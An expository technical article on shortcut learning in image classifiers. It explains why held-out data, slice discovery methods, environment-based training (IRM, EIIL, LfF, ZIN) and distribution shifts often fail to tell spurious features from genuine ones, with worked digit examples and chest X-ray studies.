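Slices defined by both label and colour, such as "label 1 and colour 0", expose the shortcut completely, even on the noisy digits, where no input feature predicts the residual of an optimal model. The proof that no input feature predicts the residual averages over the labels for a fixed input, so it doesn't cover slices that also depend on the label. The table shows the four cells of label and colour when shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour matches it 85% of the time. The last column gives the average residual of the best predictor that uses both features.

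| Label | Colour | Share of images | Error when following colour | Error when following shape | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 42.5% | 0% | 25% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 7.5% | 100% | 25% | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 42.5% | 0% | 25% | −0.13 |
| 0 | 1 | 7.5% | 100% | 25% | −0.73 |

The residuals still cancel within each colour. Among images with colour 1, 85% have an average residual of 0.13 and 15% have one of −0.73, which together average to zero. They no longer cancel when each colour is split by label into separate cells. The evidence for the shortcut is the difference in average residual between two cells with the same label and different colours. This difference is zero for the model that follows shape and as large as it can be for the model that follows colour. A non-zero residual in a single cell isn't evidence by itself, because any prediction below 1 leaves a positive residual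 on an image with label 1.

These cells don't help the developer lower the error, because an image's cell is unknown at prediction time. They do show that the model relies on colour, and the developer may want to remove that reliance even if accuracy falls.

To find the cells, someone has to think of splitting the data by colour. Splitting each label by an unrelated property, such as the thickness of the pen stroke, would give an error rate of about 15% in both groups. An automatic search can try many features, but only those on its list, and a long list produces false alarms. HiBug2, a slice discovery method that Konforti and colleagues tested, checks every combination of up to three concepts and keeps those with below-average accuracy. Their version of Waterbirds has 116 concepts, which give more than 250,000 possible triples, and accuracy on many of these will be below average by chance.

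### Too few counterexamples

A developer who thinks of the right feature also needs enough counterexamples to check it. If a share q of a class is counterexamples, the probability that n held-out images of the class include none is (1 − q)ⁿ. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images and 50 validation images per class (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*). With q = 1%, the probability that the 50 validation images include no counterexample is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The training images would include about 13, but the model may have memorised them.

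Finding no counterexamples in 50 images doesn't establish that they are negligible either. They could make up as much as 5.8% of the class and a sample of 50 would still have a 5% chance of containing none, since (1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. In the resampled Waterbirds set, the share of waterbirds on land is slightly smaller than that. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one counterexample when the true share is 1%, the developer would need about 300 images of the class.

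If a developer examines only the model's mistakes, a counterexample can reveal the shortcut only when the model misclassifies it. In the resampled Waterbirds set, 11 of the 819 waterbirds are on land and misclassified. A random sample of 50 waterbirds would contain none of these about half the time, even though the model misclassifies a quarter of all waterbirds on land. The same sample would contain about two misclassified waterbirds on water, and the developer would try to explain those.

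Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern, such as a small patch or faint noise, to a few training images of one class in three standard datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images each. For some patterns, one to three altered images were enough for networks to associate the pattern with the class. To measure this, the researchers added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of the class rose by more than a set amount. Accuracy on the original test images barely changed, but accuracy dropped significantly when they added the pattern to every test image.

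Held-out data would rarely expose such a shortcut. If 3 in 60,000 images contain the pattern, a held-out sample of 10,000 images from the same source contains none about 61% of the time. Any images with the pattern would belong to the associated class, so the pattern would help the model classify them correctly. A larger sample from the training distribution doesn't help, because that distribution contains no counterexamples to the shortcut.

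### When annotators use the cue too

The data can also contain counterexamples with wrong labels. Suppose that annotators sort 1,000 photographs of landbirds, 50 of them taken over water, and mislabel 40 of those 50 as waterbirds. A model that follows the background then disagrees with the recorded labels only on the 10 that the annotators got right, while a model that identifies every bird correctly disagrees on the other 40. By the recorded labels, the better model makes four times as many mistakes, and they form a clear error slice of birds over water.

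More generally, let a be the share of counterexamples on which the annotators followed the cue. On these images, the recorded error rate is 1 − a for a model that follows the cue and a for a model that uses the intended feature, so the shortcut scores better when a exceeds one half. Even below one half, using the background improves the predicted probabilities, because the background affects the labels the annotators assign. The premise that the spurious feature adds information about the label is therefore true again for the recorded labels, though not for the true ones.

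Slicing by label and background would also miss most of the problem, because only 10 of the 50 landbirds over water are labeled as landbirds. The other 40 are labeled as waterbirds, so their labels agree with the background. Ng's routine starts from recorded mistakes, so the developer would never look at those 40. Husain and Shankar recommend having an expert review a representative sample, which has a better chance of finding them if the expert looks at the bird more carefully than the annotators did.

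### What slice discovery needs in the held-out data

Automatic slice discovery saves some of the work but depends on the same counterexamples. Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) groups held-out images by their labels, the model's predictions and their vectors from CLIP, a model for comparing images with text. To name a group, it subtracts the average vector of the group's most common class from the group's average vector, then finds the text description whose vector best matches the difference. If a group is mostly waterbirds on land, subtracting the average waterbird vector should leave something close to "land". Domino can't form that group if the held-out set has too few waterbirds on land.

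B2T (Bias-to-Text), which Kim and colleagues published in 2024, uses image captions. According to Konforti and colleagues, a captioning model first describes every image, and a keyword extractor picks out the important words. For each class, B2T then uses CLIP to score each keyword by how much more closely it matches the misclassified images than the correctly classified ones. On Waterbirds, the method found "forest", "woods" and "branch" for landbirds and "ocean", "beach" and "boat" for waterbirds. A keyword can score highly only if the classifier has misclassified images that the keyword describes. Păduraru and colleagues point out that B2T therefore needs counterexamples in the held-out set, which benchmarks such as Waterbirds and CelebA provide but more general datasets rarely do.

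CB-SLICE (Konforti et al., 2026) works on concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts such as "black bill" and derive the class from them. For each concept, it calculates how much setting that concept to present or absent would change the predicted class of the misclassified validation images. It keeps the ten most influential concepts for each class, clusters the images by the model's scores on these, and favours clusters whose members share both the true and the predicted concepts. Finally, it names each cluster by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

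Clustering a model's errors can reveal causes that a comparison of backgrounds would miss. In one Waterbirds cluster, the model misclassified landbirds as waterbirds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized. About 94% of the birds annotated as medium-sized are waterbirds. The model classified around 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone didn't explain its failures.

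Konforti and colleagues compared how well the methods recovered known error slices. For each known slice, they took the best-matching discovered slice and measured what share of its ten most typical images, and what share of all its images, belonged to the known slice. On Waterbirds, with a concept bottleneck model trained end to end, CB-SLICE scored 0.83 on the first measure and 0.76 on the second, while Domino scored 0.62 and 0.24. On an ordinary network, to which CB-SLICE doesn't apply, Domino scored 0.53 and 0.05. A person looking at the ten most typical images in a Domino slice would often see the pattern, even though most of the slice's images didn't belong to the known slice.

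The comparison favours CB-SLICE in two ways. First, CB-SLICE clusters only misclassified images, in which the known slices are already common. Given the accuracies Konforti and colleagues report, a random draw from the end-to-end model's errors would score about 0.24 on the second measure, compared with about 0.03 for a random draw from all validation images. Second, each method chose its number of slices by its own criterion, so CB-SLICE used ten on Waterbirds while Domino used only four, and four large slices can't isolate 44 waterbirds on land.

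CB-SLICE also depends on its list of concepts. The standard Waterbirds list describes parts of birds, and Konforti and colleagues added four concepts for the backgrounds. They acknowledge that the method may do worse when concepts are missing. The search through combinations is automatic, but somebody therefore has to think of the spurious feature before the method can name it.

Other recent methods also depend on errors. ShortcutProbe compares held-out examples that the model correctly assigned to a class with those it wrongly assigned to the same class, and looks for what they have in common. It searches the model's internal representation for components that would produce the shared prediction, then retrains the last layer not to use them. If the model never wrongly assigns a held-out example to a class, there is nothing to compare for that class.

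The benchmarks for these methods can't measure how often they miss a shortcut that causes no errors, because researchers define the correct answers as groups with known errors. *GH-ESD* introduces a benchmark that is a clear example. Three researchers studied the pooled mistakes of four object detectors and a segmentation model and defined 42 hypotheses about what went wrong. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching mistakes to the hypotheses. For every object outside the resulting slices, the team replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer, so the only remaining errors were ones it had already explained. The benchmark is a fair test of whether a method can recover known slices, but it could not include a shortcut that the models had used successfully.

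### Training data without counterexamples

Păduraru and colleagues tested what happens when the training data contain no counterexamples. They removed the minority groups, such as waterbirds on land, from Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, then trained a linear classifier in several ways on top of a fixed pretrained model. The table gives the accuracy in the worst group.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
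|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.2% | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| GroupDRO | 38.9% | 8.1% | 18.7% |
| Regularised against random concepts | 46.6% | 9.4% | 19.1% |
| Regularised against cues named by Lg | 50.4% | 8.3% | – |
| Regularised against cues named by BEE | 57.9% | 10.4% | 31.3% |

In this setting, GroupDRO has no group on which the background shortcut fails. The only groups left in Waterbirds are landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so the worst group is just the worst class, and a model that uses only the background can classify both perfectly. The 4.3-point difference between GroupDRO and ordinary training is smaller than the variation between runs, which was more than five points for each method.

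The regularised models used names of cues, such as "lake". BEE, the researchers' own method, obtained these names from the classifier's weights, while Lg, an earlier method, obtained them from concepts that were unusually common in one class. The pretrained model represents words and inputs in the same space, so the researchers could measure how similar each class's weights were to a cue. They added a penalty for differences in this similarity between classes. If the penalty fell to zero, the weights for both kinds of bird would be equally similar to "lake".

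On Waterbirds, the cues from BEE raised worst-group accuracy by 14.7 points over ordinary training. Random concepts unrelated to the classes raised it by 3.4 points, so most of the gain came from finding the right cues. On CivilComments, the gain was 12.7 points, and random concepts produced almost none of it. On CelebA, the gain was under one point, and the model still misclassified about nine in ten examples in the worst group, even though BEE's cues included "man".

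The improvement on Waterbirds and CivilComments came without any counterexamples in training, but it required knowledge from outside the labelled examples. Before ranking the cues, Păduraru and colleagues used a language model and a dictionary of word relations to remove every concept related to a class. That step kept "lake" as a possible shortcut and discarded the names of birds. They could not have made that distinction from the examples, labels and predictions alone, because in the remaining training data the lake predicted the label as well as the bird did.

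## Can a pattern of errors tell a shortcut from a genuine feature?

Suppose a developer sorts the digits by label and colour and finds that all 1,500 of the model's errors are on images whose colour contradicts the label. Any model that follows colour would make exactly these errors, so the pattern shows that the model relies on colour, but not that colour is a shortcut. If the designers had wanted a model that classifies by colour, the same errors would only reflect noisy labels.

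### Two processes behind the same table

Lin and colleagues built the digit example to show that even unlimited data of this kind would not settle the question. They describe two processes that could have produced the images, each with two equally common environments.

If shape is the genuine feature, a coin flip picks the shape, and the label matches it with probability 75%. The colour then copies the label with probability 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. If colour is the genuine feature, a coin flip picks the colour, and the label matches it with probability 85%. The shape then copies the label with probability 80% in one environment and 70% in the other. The table gives the share of images each environment produces.

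| Process and environment | Both match the label | Only shape matches | Only colour matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape genuine, colour matches 80% | 60% | 15% | 20% | 5% |
| Shape genuine, colour matches 90% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| **Average, shape genuine** | 63.75% | 11.25% | 21.25% | 3.75% |
| Colour genuine, shape matches 80% | 68% | 12% | 17% | 3% |
| Colour genuine, shape matches 70% | 59.5% | 10.5% | 25.5% | 4.5% |
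| **Average, colour genuine** | 63.75% | 11.25% | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Both averages equal the developer's original table of 10,000 examples. Once someone has pooled the environments without recording each image's environment, no statistic can tell the two processes apart. That includes statistics about a model's errors, because its predictions depend only on the images.

Whether colour is the spurious feature or the genuine one matters once the spurious association changes. Suppose the spurious feature comes to match the label on only 10% of images. A model that follows colour then drops from 85% accuracy to 10% if colour is spurious and shape is genuine, but stays at 85% if the roles are reversed.

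### Why more data from the same source can't settle it

Lin and colleagues prove that the ambiguity doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Their theorem covers data pooled from several environments in which some features are invariant, meaning they directly cause the label, and others are spurious but associated with it. For any such data, there is another process that produces exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels but has different invariant features, including at least one that was spurious in the original process.

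The proof relies on the fact that a joint distribution can be factored in more than one order. With C for the invariant features, S for the spurious ones and Y for the label,

P(C)·P(Y|C)·P(S|Y,C) = P(S)·P(Y|S)·P(C|Y,S).

Each side of the equation describes a way to generate data. The left side draws C, then a label that depends on C, then S. The right side draws S, then a label that depends on S alone, then C. Both sides equal P(C,S,Y), so they produce the same distribution, but on the right S is the direct cause of the label. For the digits, the right side means flipping a coin for the colour, giving the label an 85% chance of matching it, and then drawing a shape that matches the label 75% of the time. When there are several invariant features, the proof swaps only one of them with the spurious ones. The proof reproduces the pooled distribution but, unlike the digit example, doesn't specify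 how the new process would vary between environments.

Lin and colleagues define invariant features as direct causes because the probability of the label given its direct causes stays the same under any intervention that doesn't act on the label itself. Under this definition, whether a feature is genuine is a fact about the world, and the theorem shows that the pooled data don't settle it. This result is stronger than it would be if "genuine" only meant "what the designers want", where the ambiguity would be obvious because two teams could want different things from the same dataset.

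A feature can also meet one of the two definitions but not the other. Doctors want a model to detect pneumonia from the shadow on an X-ray, but that shadow is an effect of the disease, not a cause.

### Five models on two benchmarks

Lin and colleagues tested several training methods on CMNIST, a coloured-digit benchmark, and MCOLOR, a variant they built. The intended feature is shape in CMNIST and colour in MCOLOR. In the shifted test data, the spurious feature matched the label on only 10% of images.

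| Training | Receives true environments | CMNIST, training | CMNIST, shifted test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended feature only | no | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary | no | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | no | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| LfF | no | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| IRM | yes | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |

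The pooled training data have the same distribution in both benchmarks, so a method that receives only images and labels should learn about the same model from each. A short calculation suggests that this happened. Suppose a model gives the label that both features indicate when they agree, and follows colour on a share a of the images where they disagree. Its accuracy on the shifted test is 0.75 − 0.65a on CMNIST and 0.10 + 0.75a on MCOLOR. The scores for ordinary training imply that a is about 0.93 on both benchmarks. For LfF it is 0.83 on CMNIST and 0.86 on MCOLOR, and for EIIL 0.12 and 0.10. Each of these methods favours the same feature on both benchmarks, which helps on one and hurts on the other. The share changes much only for IRM, from 0.13 on CMNIST to almost 1 on MCOLOR.

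IRM stands for invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. It looks for a representation Φ of the input for which the same prediction rule is best in every environment:

E[Y | Φ(X) = h, e₁] = E[Y | Φ(X) = h, e₂]

for every value h and every pair of environments e₁ and e₂. On CMNIST, images with colour 1 have label 1 in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other, so colour fails this test. Shape passes, with 75% in both. On MCOLOR, colour passes with 85% in both and shape fails. A model that ignores its input would also pass, so IRM minimises the ordinary loss at the same time. In practice, it multiplies the model's outputs by a constant fixed at 1 and adds a penalty for every environment in which a slightly different constant would lower the loss.

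IRM's guarantee requires many environments and data generated by a linear process, as Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) point out in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. They also cite a comparison on image tasks in which neither IRM nor similar methods consistently beat ordinary training. Recovery is also statistically impossible when the environments differ too little, according to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026). But given suitable environments, IRM can use information that the pooled data lack. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) likewise shows that differences between environments can resolve an ambiguity that is unavoidable when all environments are alike.

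### Guessing the environments from a biased model

Creager and colleagues introduced EIIL for data without environment labels. It trains a reference model normally, then splits the training examples into two environments to maximize that model's IRM penalty. It then trains a new model on the two environments with IRM or a similar method. Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only the spurious feature, splitting the examples by whether that feature agrees with the label maximizes the violation of invariance between the two environments.

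On the digits, the reference model relies mostly on colour, so the ideal split puts the 8,500 images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the remaining 1,500 in the other. Shape matches the label on 75% of the images in each environment (6,375 of 8,500 and 1,125 of 1,500), so IRM relies on shape. This is correct for CMNIST, where EIIL did about as well as IRM with the true environments, but wrong for MCOLOR, where the calculation is the same. Because the split depends on the label, it can make even a direct cause of the label look unstable, as Lin and colleagues also prove.

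EIIL works only if ordinary training learns the spurious feature. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, tested this by varying the share of wrong labels on CMNIST. With more than 20% wrong labels, EIIL matched or beat IRM. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ordinary training. Below 10%, where shape predicts the label better than colour does, ordinary training did well and EIIL failed.

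A simulation by Lin and colleagues has the same pattern. The spurious feature matched the label 99.9% of the time in one period and 70% in another, or about 85% on average. When the intended feature matched the label 80% of the time, EIIL raised accuracy in the worst of four test environments from 25.8% to 49.2%, but when it matched 90% of the time, EIIL lowered worst-case accuracy from 57.3% to 16.8%. So a developer who applies EIIL to a model without a shortcut can make the model much worse.

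### Learning from a biased model's mistakes

LfF, short for learning from failure, also starts from a model that is supposed to be biased. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks at once. The biased network minimises (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the recorded label and q is a number between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is p^q times that of log loss, so examples that the network already predicts well have more influence, and whatever it learned first becomes stronger. The other network learns from the same examples with weights of

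L_B / (L_B + L_D),

where L_B and L_D are the log losses of the biased network and the other network on that example. The weight is close to 1 if only the biased network does badly. On coloured digits where 99.5% of the training images had the colour typical of their digit, LfF raised accuracy on balanced test data from 35.3% to 63.4%.

On MCOLOR, LfF did worse than ordinary training, as expected if it moves a model away from the easy feature, which is the right one there. Its 21.2% on CMNIST is harder to explain, because there the easy feature is the spurious one. Lin and colleagues don't give a specific cause, but label noise may be part of the explanation. The digits that Nam and colleagues used have correct labels, while a quarter of the labels in CMNIST contradict the shape. Images whose label contradicts both shape and colour are hard for any network that uses either feature, and giving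 them more weight doesn't teach the network to use shape.

### Knowledge of the task

Lin and colleagues argue that researchers need something beyond images and labels to choose between the possible explanations, and that they should say what it is. They don't conclude that shortcuts can't be found.

Telling a shortcut from a genuine feature often requires knowledge of the task. Everyone knows that a digit's colour doesn't determine which digit it is, but medical images require more specialised knowledge. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect pneumonia and COVID-19 and found that the networks focused on regions outside the lungs. They judged these regions irrelevant because both diseases mainly affect the lungs. They couldn't have learned this from the labels, because the healthy and diseased scans in both datasets came mostly from different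 sources, so marks left by the source did predict the disease.

The same researchers trained a network to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. When the diseased patients had a chest drain, the network had an AUC of 0.94, meaning it ranked a random diseased scan above a random healthy one 94% of the time. When they had no drain, its AUC was 0.74. This large difference alone is compatible with the drain being a genuine feature. It is evidence of a shortcut only to someone who knows that doctors insert chest drains to treat pneumothorax, so a drain indicates that someone has already diagnosed the patient.

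### Metadata such as time and place

Developers can also use metadata to tell a shortcut from a genuine feature. If each digit image had a date, and one environment came before the other, the developer could check which feature, colour or shape, had changed in how well it matched the label. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, automates this check. It learns to assign examples to environments using only their metadata, Z, and chooses the assignment that makes the association between the model's features and the label vary as much as possible between environments. At the same time, it trains the model to use features whose association with the label remains stable.

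Lin and colleagues prove that two conditions on Z are necessary for this to work and, under some further assumptions, sufficient. First, Z must add no information about the label beyond what the invariant features contain. Second, for every spurious feature, some split by Z must change the feature's association with the label. They tested the second condition in a simulation in which the spurious association varied along one map coordinate but not the other. ZIN reached a worst-case accuracy of 77.2% when it used the coordinate along which the association varied and 16.8% when it used the other.

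On real data, the gains were smaller but still considerable. In a version of CelebA where the task is to detect smiling and the spurious feature is gender, ordinary training had a worst-case accuracy of 47.6%. ZIN did no better with one annotation about each face, but reached 67.3% with seven, none of which was gender. In a second task, models learned to classify land cover from satellite data collected outside Africa and were tested on data from Africa. Ordinary training reached 58.3% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for ZIN with climate data and 66.1% for ZIN with location. Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker result with climate to the fact that climate helps to predict what grows somewhere, which violates the condition that Z add nothing about the label.

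Chen, Bian and colleagues object in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) that metadata are often unavailable or expensive for graph data such as molecules, and that nobody can verify the conditions without making more assumptions. This seems right, since checking whether Z adds anything to the invariant features requires knowing which features are invariant. Metadata reduce, but don't eliminate, what the developer has to know about the task.

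Chen and colleagues assume instead that the same feature has the stronger association with the label in every environment, and they claim that this resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample. The assumption does exclude one of Chen and colleagues' own examples, in which the invariant feature mismatches the label 20% of the time and the spurious one 10% or 30%, so that the pooled rates are equal. But both digit processes satisfy the assumption, and their pooled tables are still identical. Colour matches the label more often than shape in every environment, whether shape is genuine (80% or 90% against 75%) or colour is (85% against 80% or 70%). To decide which feature is genuine, Chen and colleagues' method, GALA, uses an assistant model that is supposed to learn the spurious one. GALA separates the examples that the assistant gets right from those it gets wrong, then looks for what examples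 with the same label have in common across the two groups. As with EIIL and LfF, using it requires some reason to think that a network will learn the spurious feature and not the genuine one.

### Are shortcuts simpler, or learned earlier?

The usual reason is that shortcuts are easier to learn. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) provides theoretical support for this. In its simplified setting, the training error along each pattern in the data shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where t is the training time, η is the learning rate and λ is larger for patterns that dominate more of the examples. A shortcut shared by most of the training set therefore has a large λ, so the network learns it quickly. In experiments on standard benchmarks, Lim and colleagues found that shortcuts predicted the label less well than the intended features did but were more closely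 aligned with the patterns that networks learn fastest.

In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) suggest that a large model may be using a shortcut if a very simple model does almost as well. They trained a large network on coloured digits, and it classified 99.9% of coloured test digits correctly but only 38.4% of uncoloured ones. A simple linear classifier came within three percentage points of it on the coloured digits, so this comparison would have correctly flagged the large network.

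Murali and colleagues examine the network's layers instead of its errors. They define an example's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the network's classification stops changing, and treat a cluster of examples at very low depths as a possible sign of a shortcut. In their experiments, the cluster appeared within the first two passes through the training data, while accuracy did not reveal the problem.

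Both signs need testing on tasks where the intended feature is the simple one. Nam and colleagues ran such a test by swapping the roles of colour and digit. Murali and colleagues placed one image above another, then kept the intended image the same and varied how hard the spurious one was. The last column gives accuracy after the researchers removed the association or blanked out the spurious image.

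| Intended feature | Spurious feature | Easier to learn | Accuracy without the spurious cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | spurious | 50.3% |
| Colour | Digit | intended | 99.97% |
| Coat or dress | Handwritten 0 or 1 | spurious | 50.8% |
| Coat or dress | Aeroplane or car | intended | 99.0% |

The coat-or-dress task has two classes, so 50.8% is no better than guessing. On held-out data that still contained the association, both networks for that task scored above 99%.

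These results support the claim that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the intended one. A developer searching for shortcuts needs the converse, that an easily learned feature is spurious. The task with colour as the intended feature is a counterexample. A network learns colour quickly there too, and a simple classifier should do almost as well as a large one, so the warning would be a false alarm. The pooled training data of CMNIST and MCOLOR have the same distribution, so learning speed and prediction depth should be the same on both, even though colour is a shortcut only on CMNIST.

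A simple solution is therefore more suspicious on a hard task than on an easy one. Dagaev and colleagues limit their argument to hard problems, which they think are unlikely to have trivial solutions that evolution and decades of engineering have missed. They concede that nobody can be certain what is a shortcut. Murali and colleagues likewise find an early cluster most suspicious when the task is hard. This reasoning is reasonable for pneumothorax, which even radiologists find difficult to detect, but it requires knowing how hard the task ought to be.

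It isn't always obvious which feature will be simple for a network, partly because that depends on the network's design. This is why a fully connected network could tell stars from moons by their position but a convolutional one could not. When Lim and colleagues mapped what a small network learns fastest in CelebA's hair-colour task, they found the edges of the face and the background rather than the hair, even though the intended feature might seem the easy one.

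## What does data from another distribution reveal?

Suppose a developer tests the colour-following digit model on new images and its accuracy falls from 85% to 65%. The cause could be the shortcut or a harder mix of images. The developer can't tell which without knowing what changed between the two datasets.

### Which shifts expose a shortcut

Under covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. The best predictor for the training distribution, E[Y|X], therefore remains the best, because it minimises the squared error for each input separately. If shape and colour disagreed on every new image, and colour still matched the label on 65.4% of them, the model that follows colour would drop from 85% accuracy to 65.4% but still do better than the model that follows shape.

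*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for multicalibration. If the class of test functions is rich enough, a model that nearly passes the audit on the training distribution also has nearly the lowest possible squared error after a covariate shift. An optimal colour-using model passes this audit, so it has this guarantee, but only for covariate shifts.

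Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. E[Y|X] then differs between distributions, so no single predictor can be optimal on all of them. This is the shift that makes a shortcut harmful. Wu and colleagues extend the audit to cover it by letting the test functions depend on the label as well as the input. If the tests include the ratio of each environment's probabilities to the pooled ones, passing the audit is essentially equivalent to satisfying the invariance that IRM is designed to find. Calculating those ratios requires data from each environment, so the extended audit can't replace such data.

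A shortcut can also cause errors on inputs that training never covered. If shape and colour always matched in training, a small set of images on which they disagree would be enough to show whether a model uses shape or colour.

*Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (Hu, Sang and colleagues, 2021) compares different distribution shifts on two tasks. The networks classified gender in CelebA portraits, where hair colour shouldn't matter, and handwritten digits, where the colour of the digit shouldn't matter. The table gives average accuracy over six networks for the portraits and five for the digits.

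| What changed in the test data | Portraits, held-out | Portraits, shifted | Digits, held-out | Digits, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which colours occurred | 97.9% | 87.8% | 93.9% | 37.9% |
| How colours went with labels | 99.1% | 28.3% | 97.6% | 0.3% |
| Both | 97.0% | 67.7% | 96.7% | 20.9% |

Changing the association lowered accuracy by far the most. The combined shift lowered it less because the researchers made that shift less extreme. The first row is more surprising, because colour had no association with the label in that row's training data. In a separate test, a network trained on 1,000 red digits classified 98.9% of red test digits correctly, but only 27.1% of yellow ones and 9.1% of blue ones. Red couldn't have been a shortcut, since every training digit was red. The network had never had to learn to ignore colour. A drop in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs therefore doesn't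 prove that a model uses a shortcut.

### How much error the reliance adds

When colour matches the label on 10% of the digit images and shape still matches it on 75%, the model that follows colour is 10% accurate. Its squared error rises from 0.109 to 0.49 because it gives the true label a probability of 0.346 on the 67.5% of images where only shape matches, and 0.056 on the 22.5% where neither feature matches. The shape-only model keeps its accuracy of 75% and its squared error of 0.1875.

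A milder shift would not change which model scores better. The colour-following model has higher accuracy when colour matches more than 75% of labels, and lower squared error when it matches more than about 70%. On a test set with an 80% match, its accuracy would fall by five points, but it would still score better on both measures.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, derive the extra error that reliance causes in deployment. Let h be the model's prediction, C the intended features and S the spurious one. Let h̄ = E[h|C] be the prediction averaged over S in the deployment data, for given intended features. Writing h − Y as (h̄ − Y) + (h − h̄), then squaring and averaging, gives

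E[(h − Y)²] = E[(h̄ − Y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²] + 2·E[(h − h̄)(h̄ − Y)].

For fixed C, h̄ is a constant, and h − h̄ varies only with S and averages zero. If S and Y are independent given C in deployment, the last term is therefore zero, and reliance on S adds exactly

E[(h − h̄)²].

This quantity is positive whenever S changes the prediction. Tanaka and colleagues include the condition in their definition of a spurious feature. In training, such a feature has information about the label that the intended features lack, and in deployment it has none.

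The digits meet the condition when colour matches the label half the time. When they don't meet it, the last term equals minus twice the average covariance between prediction and label among images with the same shape, and it can be positive or negative.

| Colour matches the label | Error after averaging over colour | Added by variation with colour | Last term | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
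| 85% | 0.1875 | 0.0785 | −0.1570 | 0.1090 |
| 50% | 0.1985 | 0.0895 | 0 | 0.2880 |
| 10% | 0.2378 | 0.0752 | +0.1795 | 0.4925 |

In the training distribution, the last term is negative and twice the size of the variation, so relying on colour lowers the error. When colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the same term is positive and raises the error. At 50% agreement, averaging the predictions over colour would leave an error of 0.1985, slightly more than the 0.1875 of a model trained on shape alone, because the averaged predictions (0.645 and 0.355) are too close to 0.5.

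### X-rays and tissue images from other hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

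A network trained on scans from NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out scans from both, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Ranking the held-out scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital couldn't help, the network's AUC on held-out scans fell to 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. A developer would see this drop only by splitting the held-out data by hospital.

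Hospitals differ in many ways besides their rates of pneumonia, so Zech and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients each, with half the patients from each of the two sites and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sites.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two sites | AUC, Indiana |
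|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more unevenly pneumonia was distributed between the sites, the better the network did on held-out scans from those sites, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana. Reliance on this shortcut may also have made the network worse in Indiana, but that is less certain because the Indiana data include only 39 scans with pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest AUC there overlap.

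Collecting all the data at one hospital wouldn't have removed the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

*Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes a smaller but more extreme experiment on X-rays from the PadChest collection. The researchers selected training scans so that every patient with an enlarged heart had an X-ray taken from the front and every healthy patient had one taken from the back. The network scored 97.9% on validation data. It correctly classified 56 of the 57 test scans that kept this association, but only 21 of the 53 that broke it. A network that used only the X-ray's direction would have got all 53 wrong, so this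 one had learned something about the heart too. The paper doesn't claim that such a perfect association occurs naturally in PadChest.

Researchers have found similar results on balanced test data, where every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), networks had high training and validation accuracy, but some averaged about 50% on the balanced test, with almost 0% in the worst group. The digit model that follows colour would get the same scores on balanced images.

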